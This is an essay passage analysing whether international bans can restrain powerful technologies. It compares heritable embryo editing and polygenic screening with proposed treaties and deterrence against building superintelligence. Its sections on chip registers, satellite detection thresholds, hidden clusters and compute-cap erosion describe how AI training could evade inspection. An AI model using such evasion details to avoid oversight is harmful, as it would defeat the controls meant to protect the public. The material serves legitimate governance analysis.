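Hunt still gave the figure of 70 countries in July 2026, but some of the language about heritable editing has softened. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved it from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes the guidelines that South Africa's health department issued in May 2024 as more encouraging than those of other countries.

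International oversight remains weak. In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for governing human genome editing and proposed to review progress within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) notes that the WHO had published no such review by the end of 2025.

### He Jiankui and the change in Chinese law

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9 on embryos whose father had HIV. He altered CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells, to try to make the children resistant. Doctors already had safer ways of helping a man with HIV father an uninfected child, so the edit met no urgent medical need.

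He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, in November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. The summit's organisers said that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a responsible path toward them.

China had prohibited such experiments in ethical guidelines since 2003, but breaking the guidelines carried no specific criminal penalty, so the prohibition had almost no force until someone broke it. Prosecutors used a law against practising medicine without a licence, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Zou and colleagues add that the ethics committee at his institution had not followed the regulations either.

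In May 2020 China strengthened its rules by adding an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code, and in December it criminalized illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos. The amended laws forbid implanting an edited embryo in a human or an animal. In July 2024 a national ethics committee declared that any clinical research on heritable editing was irresponsible and not allowed, but set out conditions for allowing it later, including proof of safety and broad social consensus. Zou and colleagues think this shows a more favourable attitude to innovation than China's earlier policies did.

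The breach led to stricter law in the country where it happened and showed other scientists what they would risk by repeating it. After the scandal, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and that parents should make the decision. He was the sort of person Vinge's argument relies on, a willing scientist living under a different government. But by 2025 he had not gone ahead, because the Russian authorities had not given their approval.

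### The moratorium call and the new companies

In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They considered the technique unsafe and saw no compelling medical need for it (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the organisations, said that researchers lacked the tools to make it safe and would lack them for at least ten years.

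They asked governments to strengthen their prohibitions, and institutions to deny funding and academic rewards to researchers doing unsanctioned work and restrict access to the equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, but it was meant to guide legislators.

The organisations also had their own interests. Their members develop treatments that change a patient's body cells without affecting descendants, and they feared that a disaster with edited babies would damage trust in the whole field. Embryo editing could also compete with these treatments, which often cost millions of dollars per patient. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand. These interests don't make the organisations' safety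 warnings false, but they show that competition between industries can favour a ban as well as undermine one.

Companies began to challenge the consensus in the same year. Undark lists three American startups that journalists identified in 2025 as considering pregnancies with edited embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive (Harrington's company). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. The therapy organisations repeated their call in November 2025 in response to such commercial efforts, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Tim Hunt, who was the Alliance's chief executive at the time of the original call, defended the call again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026).

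NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's laboratory in New York that September. Origin's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases and use them to test which editing tools correct the mutations. Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie hopes to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift that ban.

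Tie says she wants only to help people have healthy children. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov doubts that the companies are honest and thinks their real business is improving babies. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open in countries with looser rules. That would fit Stock's prediction, but in September 2026 Charo still described it as a future risk.

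### Screening on sale

Governments have done much less to restrict screening for polygenic traits. Embryo screening is legal in the United States, and the first child selected with a polygenic score was born soon after He Jiankui's twins. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that companies offer scores for the risk of diseases such as diabetes and cancer, and for height, skin colour and educational attainment. It also reports that professional societies have warned against using the scores in this way.

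Those warnings are not binding. Researchers wrote in Live Science (2026) that there is no agreed standard of accuracy for choosing embryos, and that little requires companies to disclose which studies they rely on. British law was stricter as of 2019, allowing embryo screening only to prevent serious inherited disease, according to BioNews' *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

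*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* reports that about 81 percent of some 1,400 Americans surveyed approved of screening embryos for cancer and 77 percent for schizophrenia, but they were less favourable to screening for traits. PRI (2013) reported Stock's claim that between a third and two thirds of parents would "absolutely" enhance their children if they could. Approving of embryo screening is easier than using it, however, because using it requires a woman to go through IVF. About 2.6 percent of American births in 2023 involved IVF, well above the share in 2002, but most of those parents used it because they had trouble conceiving.

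### How large the advantage is

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out what parents could gain by implanting the embryo with the highest score. They defined the gain as the difference between that embryo's expected trait and the average for the couple's embryos, and derived an approximate formula:

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × *r* × √(ln *n*)

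Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, *r* is the correlation between score and trait, and *n* is the number of embryos. The gain is proportional to *r* but grows only slowly with *n*, because each additional embryo is less likely than the last to have the highest score so far.

They tested the formula on simulated embryos, made by combining the genomes of real adults. At the time, scores explained about 24 percent of the variation in height and 4 percent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 centimetres or 3 IQ points. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 centimetres or 2.5 IQ points.

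Scores have improved since. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025), researchers combined scores for intelligence and education, and the result explained 12 percent of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. That makes *r* about 0.35. For a couple with ten embryos, the calculation has four steps:

1. Scores vary less among siblings than among strangers. The variance within a family is half that of the population, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 times as large.
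2. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best embryo's score is therefore about 1.09 population standard deviations above the family average (0.71 × 1.54).
3. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the expected gain is 1.09 × 0.35 × 15, or about 5.7 points. The approximate formula gives about 6.
4. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. The gain is therefore smaller, perhaps 3.8 points.

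Part of a score's predictive power comes from differences between the families people grew up in, which don't help in choosing between siblings. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* (2024) found that the effect of a cognitive score on school achievement fell by more than a third within families. The figure of 3.8 is a rough estimate because it is based on a fall of exactly one third, applied to IQ instead of school achievement. The same correction would reduce the 2019 estimate from 3 points to about 2.

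The real gain is smaller for several reasons. With five embryos it falls to about 2.9 points, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, which Karavani's co-authors wrote for general readers, adds that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Selecting for several traits also reduces the gain on each, and selecting for higher IQ may raise the risk of autism and anorexia.

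An average gain of 3.8 points is also hard to notice in any one child. If the difference between two siblings' IQs has a standard deviation of about 15 points, the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores predict height better than IQ, but when Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of them.

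Editing could in principle achieve much more, because it isn't limited to what the parents' genes produce. Stock thought many things would be easy, and pointed to fruit flies and roundworms whose life span researchers had roughly doubled by changing one gene. But in people, the variants linked to complex traits usually have tiny effects. *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature* in 2025, puts most of these effects below about 1 percent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. Matching the gain from choosing among ten embryos would then take at least 25 successful edits. Even if each edit had a 95 percent chance of working properly, all 25 would work in only 28 percent of embryos. Some rare or artificial changes may have larger effects, but scientists would know less about their dangers.

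### Why a slow benefit tempts states less

The gain for a whole country would be tiny at present. If all American parents who use IVF (2.6 percent of births) chose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten, the average IQ of that year's children would rise by about 0.1 points (0.026 × 3.8). A government might care more about exceptional people than about the average. The share of selected children with an IQ above 145 would roughly double, from 1.3 to 3 per thousand. But the country would have only about 3 percent more such people in that age group, because so few children would be selected.

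Even if a government could apply selection to every birth, the effect would build up slowly. Five years after the first selected children started work, they would make up five of the roughly 45 birth years in the workforce, and the average worker's IQ would have risen by about 0.4 points. A government that values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's would value a benefit twenty years away at only 12 percent.

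A rival that copied the programme after five years would never be more than five age groups behind, again a difference of about 0.4 points. If it waited 25 years to see how the first children turned out, it could fall behind by about 2 points. That might matter, but it would hardly force a government to act before it knows whether the technique is safe.

Automation takes effect much faster than genetic enhancement. A company that buys a better scheduling program can use it in every office within weeks, and its competitors soon see the effect on prices. An army can install new software on thousands of machines at once. The fear of falling behind therefore puts much more pressure on governments to allow automation than to allow genetic enhancement. If bans on embryo editing hold, that is only weak evidence that bans on automation would.

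The delay matters less to parents, who care about their child's whole life and may pay now to spare the child a disease at fifty, so it does not weaken most of Stock's argument.

### Why edited births have remained so rare

The technique's limits explain much of the record so far. In 2026 the teams of Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia reported that base editing damaged the chromosomes of human embryos less than CRISPR-Cas9 had. But some embryos carried the change in only some of their cells, a problem called mosaicism, and both teams found edits in the wrong places. Egli told Hunt that the field was still near the bottom of "a long stairway". Stock claimed that nobody will be able to stop the technique if it is safe. Because it is not yet safe, the record cannot yet refute him.

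Stock was right that medicine would help advance the technique. Egli chose two of his target genes because researchers had already studied them closely for treating patients. In 2025, doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a rare metabolic disease. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had considered editing human embryos a non-starter six years earlier, but said the new embryo research made its use in medicine a possibility again.

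Yet an immature technique doesn't always stay off the market. Companies in the United States sell polygenic screening although professional societies say it isn't ready, while companies that edit embryos do so only in the laboratory and hope to change the law. This suggests that the American ban has some effect. But editing is also riskier, since a bad edit could injure a child and ruin the company, while a useless score leaves a healthy embryo unharmed. Fear of lawsuits might have kept cautious firms from starting pregnancies even without a ban, but it probably wouldn't have stopped everyone, as He Jiankui's case shows.

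Weak demand also helped, because couples who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually do so by screening embryos. Screening can fail when a couple has few embryos. Nicole Ezra has a mutation that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer, and each of her embryos has an even chance of inheriting it. The chance that all of them carry it is about 3 percent with five embryos, but 25 percent with two. She and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin and donated embryos to it, obtained one healthy embryo after several rounds of IVF and lost the pregnancy. Couples in this position badly want an alternative, but they are few, and parents who want cleverer or taller children still have little to gain from editing.

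The three causes also affect one another. Bans deter investors and keep doctors from learning by trial, which slows the technique's development, and a poor technique attracts few customers who might lobby against the bans. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who spent six years in the field, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take embryo editing to the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025. The bans have probably delayed edited births by deterring people such as Rebrikov, though nobody can say by how many years. They have not yet been tested by a technique that works and that many parents want.

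## Detecting and stopping defectors

Against a ban that covers every country, Vinge's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the parties cannot find the defectors or cannot stop them. To defeat it, the parties need four things:

- a definition of the forbidden act that inspectors can apply before the harm happens;
- a sign of the act that inspectors can see;
- a scarce input that the act requires, so that inspectors know where to look;
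- a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

Any ban on superhuman intelligence is hard to define, because nobody can reliably tell how capable a machine will be before it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore propose to limit the computation used to train an AI system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. But the treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build such an AI. If the limits are low enough, Vinge's surprised researchers would break the rule well before they reached the dangerous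 step, even if they did not know they were approaching it.

Inspectors can't always detect a violation just by seeing the equipment. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States that want to limit the military uses don't want to lose the civilian ones. A chip that can train a forbidden system can also run a permitted one, so inspectors need to know what it is being used for.

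The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains 9 units if its cheating succeeds, but gains nothing and suffers a penalty if inspectors catch it. If the chance of being caught is 50%, any penalty above 9 units deters the state. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed 81 units (9 × 0.9/0.1).

Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that Washington often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process. According to a more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks, states can agree on arms control in tense times as well as calm ones, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Unlike an agreement on missiles, which may well survive a few violations, a ban on superhuman intelligence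 might collapse after one.

### Why states keep inspectors out

States rarely agree to limit their arms, although both sides in an arms race would save money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much. Someone who visits a base to look for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. Inspection must reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state much easier to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

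In their model, state B decides whether to arm, and state A watches. Each period of arming costs B an amount *c* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ. An agreement saves the two sides an amount *S*, which they would otherwise lose through arming or war. If B hardly discounts the future, an agreement without inspectors can hold when

*S* × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λ*G* − *c*

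Here *G* is what B would gain by becoming newly armed. The left side is the most A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that A learns of a breach. The right side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating.

Suppose *S* is 5, *c* is 1, λ is 5 percent and *G* is 40. The agreement can hold if A notices at least 16 percent of failed attempts. If *G* is 80, A must notice at least 58 percent. A must therefore watch more closely when the weapon is more decisive, and at some point its own satellites and spies are no longer enough. If B admits inspectors, τ rises, but so do A's prospects in a war with B, and A may be tempted to break the agreement itself.

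Coe and Vaynman examined arms races that account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspectors only in rare cases when the risk seemed small.

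These cases make arms control look difficult but not hopeless. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

Inspectors in a data centre might see military secrets, customers' data or a company's training methods. Scher and colleagues would forbid them to remove data from a training site, and would rely more on automated checks at sensitive facilities. A country that suspected a hidden site in another country could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto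 would arouse suspicion, but the other country would have to rely on its intelligence services to find out more.

### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

In the repeated arms race discussed earlier, a player who cheated gained 9 units once and then lost 1 in every later round, so restraint held only if the players' patience, δ, was at least 0.9.

Suppose instead that detection takes *k* rounds, and that the cheat gains 9 in each of them. The gains add up to 9(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and the later losses to δᵏ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if δᵏ is at least 0.9, which means

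δ ≥ 0.9^(1/*k*)

The threshold rises from 0.9 when cheating is detected after one round to about 0.97 after three and 0.99 after twelve. The formula also gives the longest detection delay at which an agreement still holds. A government that values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's has no reason to cheat if inspectors would catch it within about two years.

Two years is a comfortable margin for most weapons, but it is useless if a cheat can win the contest permanently within that time. Inspectors then have to find the project before it succeeds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity, could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours and a hundred times the limit in about four months. Acquiring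 the chips and preparing a building for them would usually take longer, so inspectors have a better chance of finding the cluster before training begins.

### Why chips are the input to watch

People can copy a program or a training method in seconds, but the most capable AI systems also need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares these chips to uranium, which governments learned to control in order to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

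Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that three companies make the high-speed memory. They think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and that governments could halt production if they had to.

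Under the MIRI treaty, any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to move the chips there and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would announce transfers two weeks ahead, and a broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the facility, so that they could compare the number produced with the number in use or destroyed.

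Chips sold before the treaty are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain untraced. Even a count accurate to within 1 percent could miss about 200,000 chips.

Inspectors can also look for the data centres themselves. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it without the host country's permission. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre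 container.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies to facilities that nobody has tried to hide. If a state actively conceals a site, they cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected.

Satellites can reliably find only facilities about 600 times larger than the treaty's limit of 16 chips. To find smaller ones, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, interviews with technicians, police investigations and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum abroad. These methods should work fairly well against a company that hides chips from its government. They are much weaker when the government is the defector, because it controls the police and can falsify the records.

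### What inspectors can and cannot do yet

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. At a declared data centre, the operator claims that the chips are doing certain work, and inspectors can check this by measuring the power and network traffic, or by rerunning some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished system did, so inspectors could restrict the connections to prevent training while still allowing finished systems to run.

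Many of these checks still need development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, but that most of the methods it reviews need years of research first. It lists among the main difficulties determining what a chip is doing when its owner wants to mislead inspectors. Controls built into the chips could make many inspection visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

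Governments can start now, without waiting for all of this, by stationing inspectors at large data centres and switching off any chips whose use they cannot check. But switching chips off also shuts down services that people want, which gives governments a reason to refuse the treaty or leave it.

Checking what a finished AI system is doing is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence. If later systems can, inspectors will have to monitor their everyday use as well as training, which Scher and colleagues warn might prove impossible.

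### A treaty and a threat of sabotage

The MIRI proposal is a moratorium that might last decades, until researchers have shown they can make superintelligence safe. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with more than 10²² would need approval. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that many operations to train its V3 model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier drafted a treaty based on the same kind of limit.

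Scher and colleagues argue that a ban can also constrain countries that don't agree to it. Under their proposed treaty, members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its AI chips. Scher and colleagues included this condition with North Korea in mind, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

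Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter rivals without such a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They argue that no state can tolerate a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, because the rival might succeed or might lose control of its AI. A state that makes the attempt should therefore expect others to sabotage its AI projects, by covert cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

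This proposal forbids much less. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the competition between states, and want governments to adopt AI widely in their armies and economies. But they don't set a numerical limit separating ordinary competition from a bid for dominance. Each state would have to judge its rivals' projects for itself, and might start a war if it mistook a harmless project for a bid for dominance. To reduce this risk, they suggest that states explain beforehand how they would respond to each kind of provocation, open their data centres to some scrutiny and build them far from cities.

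*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but considers it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it. It also warns that deterrence risks military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

The treaty and deterrence both ultimately rely on threats of sabotage and force, and both require states to know what their rivals are building. The treaty's main advantages are that governments would know the limits beforehand and would have regular ways to settle doubts. Deterrence can begin without an agreement, which matters because, as Scher and colleagues admit, governments did not yet have the political will for their treaty in 2025.

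### Better methods under a fixed cap

A cap on operations restrains AI only until researchers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would permit 3ᵗ times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) after *t* years. The table shows how long a cap would last at this and other rates.

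| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the cap permits 10 times the effective compute | Years until it permits 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12.6 | 25.3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Nobody knows the future rate, and an average of past years hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer architecture behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute. That is almost two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year, and another such jump could come with little warning.

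Better methods also make violations harder to find. At the threefold rate, 100 chips in a container could do after 4.2 years what once took 10,000 chips in a building that satellites could spot. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep without inspection would at first need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit, but after 4.2 years they could train an equally capable system in about a week.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency the power to do so. But a lower cap is little use against undetected facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the cap falls, inspectors lose the ability to find hidden facilities long before they lose the ability to track new chips or monitor declared sites.

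For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. If the restrictions slowed the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the cap would take about 11 years instead of 4 to become a hundred times looser. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might develop a quite different approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors could miss such a group.

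Von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep dangerous research apart from useful research for more than a few years. The treaty would permit work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, and forbid work that makes general systems more capable. Officials would have to keep redrawing that line, since a method invented for one kind of work may also advance the other. The treaty is therefore most likely to work in its early years, while violations still require large numbers of chips.

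### Why an embryo clinic is harder to watch

Germline editing is hard to detect because it requires no rare equipment or large building. An IVF clinic already has most of what editing requires, including skilled embryologists, and looks no different from outside on the day someone edits an embryo. He Jiankui announced his edited babies himself, but a more discreet doctor with equally discreet patients might never be noticed.

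The ban on editing has other advantages, though. It is clearly defined, because a doctor either starts a pregnancy with an edited embryo or doesn't. Late detection also matters less, since no state can gain a decisive lead from a few edited children. A clinic that wants many customers has to tell them what it offers, so the authorities can keep the practice small even if they miss isolated cases. They can also punish a doctor with prison or the loss of a licence, which is much easier than punishing a state.

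A ban on superhuman intelligence is easier to monitor than a ban on gene editing, as long as AI training needs large data centres, but it has to stop nearly every attempt.

### How much surveillance a ban requires

If people could build a catastrophic technology with ordinary equipment, inspecting a few large facilities would not be enough to stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem with his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance. According to The Next Web (2019), the four remedies he considered were restricting technological development, making sure that few people have destructive motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Preventive policing would mean watching people closely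 enough to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he did not conclude that governments should build such a system. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, its author accepted that he was giving one reason in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others. According to the same discussion, Bostrom also considered the drawbacks of surveillance. A government able to stop every dangerous inventor could also stop its political opponents.

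How much surveillance an AI ban needs depends heavily on how many chips a violation takes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could plausibly visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres are large enough to hold 100 H100s, and millions of other commercial buildings use about as much electricity as one of these. If home computers became powerful enough to violate the ban, inspectors would have to monitor private houses. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and are certain that it would be wrong, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

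They acknowledge that a government could abuse the powers their treaty requires, but they consider the alternative worse. Without a treaty, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This reply assumes that somebody could control superintelligence, but their main argument for the treaty is that nobody could. If nobody could, the alternative to the treaty is extinction, which would justify far more surveillance than the risk of tyranny would. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely has much less reason to accept that surveillance.

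Under the treaty, the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check on the other, so it would not create the single world authority that von Neumann thought a worldwide ban required. But those two countries would also appoint the director of the treaty's technical body, set its policy, and decide who could join them on the Executive Council, which might look to every other country much like a world authority over AI.

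## What a delay or a partial ban can achieve

Even a treaty with inspectors would probably weaken as researchers learned to train capable systems with fewer chips. Vinge may therefore be right that nobody can halt a powerful technology permanently. Restraint could still be very valuable if it delayed the technology, or if it allowed something that made the technology less dangerous to arrive first.

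### What the completion conjecture leaves open

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave a more careful version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

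Unlike Vinge, he did not rely on rivalry. People may neglect a line of research for a long time, but their instruments and general understanding keep improving. Eventually somebody reaches the same capability by another route, or finds that the neglected work now takes very little effort to complete. A ban would therefore become harder to keep even without competing states.

Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever reached it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent and successful ban on one technology would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such bans must fail is assuming the conclusion.

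The conjecture also applies only if development efforts continue. It could still be true even if no new capability arrived because civilisation had collapsed or people everywhere had given up research.

The conjecture doesn't include dates. Bostrom compared progress to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, but who will certainly have reached her destination after five. He accepted that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that the order may affect the results. He also pointed out that people who have a capability need not use it.

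Bostrom's conjecture is also about capabilities, and several technologies may provide the same capability. Most couples lose very little under a ban on editing embryos, because they can screen embryos instead. Such a ban could last for a long time without contradicting the conjecture.

### Changing the order of arrival

If the order in which technologies arrive matters, governments can try to influence it by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. Grace's example for AI is moving investment from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that try to understand those capabilities.

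Suppose a technique for making dangerous viruses will arrive four years before the vaccines that could contain them, and each year in between carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over the four years is about 34 percent. If governments delay the technique by one year and bring the vaccines forward by one, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to 19 percent. A delay can therefore help reduce the risk of a permanent loss even if both technologies still arrive.

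The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. If a discovery brings both the viruses and the vaccines forward by a year, the gap between them is still four years. Grace argues that slowing a broad area takes little understanding, since clumsy regulations do it all the time, whereas speeding up one particular thing may require a lot. So governments may find it easier to slow a whole field than to change the order of discoveries within it.

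### Joy's relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up some technologies altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he defined this relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a tiny robot might copy itself and spread out of control. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least at first. He expected that small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Like Vinge, he thought the danger would build up through small steps that each looked sensible.

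Joy rejected the protective half of differential development. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnology shield that would destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world itself. He thought defences against the other two technologies would have similar problems, and that nobody could build them in time.

His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, creating the weapons would take enormous effort, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily. This is an important exception to Vinge's first premise, because a leader gains little from an invention that its enemies will soon have. The precedent is less encouraging about whether followers will also stop, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning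 these weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in May 2000, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already studied the problem deeply.

If, as Joy argued, knowledge alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, a ban would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have no scarce material or large building to look for. He admitted that enforcement would need verification "on an unprecedented scale" and would meet strong resistance from people who valued their privacy. He also hoped that scientists would adopt an oath like that of doctors and report colleagues who broke it. That might restrain most scientists, but his argument was about the few who would misuse the knowledge.

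Relinquishment also sacrifices more than delay does. Joy expected genetic engineering to provide treatments for most diseases, and people who gave up the underlying knowledge would lose those treatments permanently. If the rest of science continued, the forbidden discoveries would also become easier to make each year.

None of this answers Joy's point about shields. Differential development works only if somebody can build a defence that keeps up with the danger, and he may be right that nobody can do that for some technologies.

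### Treating a finite delay as zero

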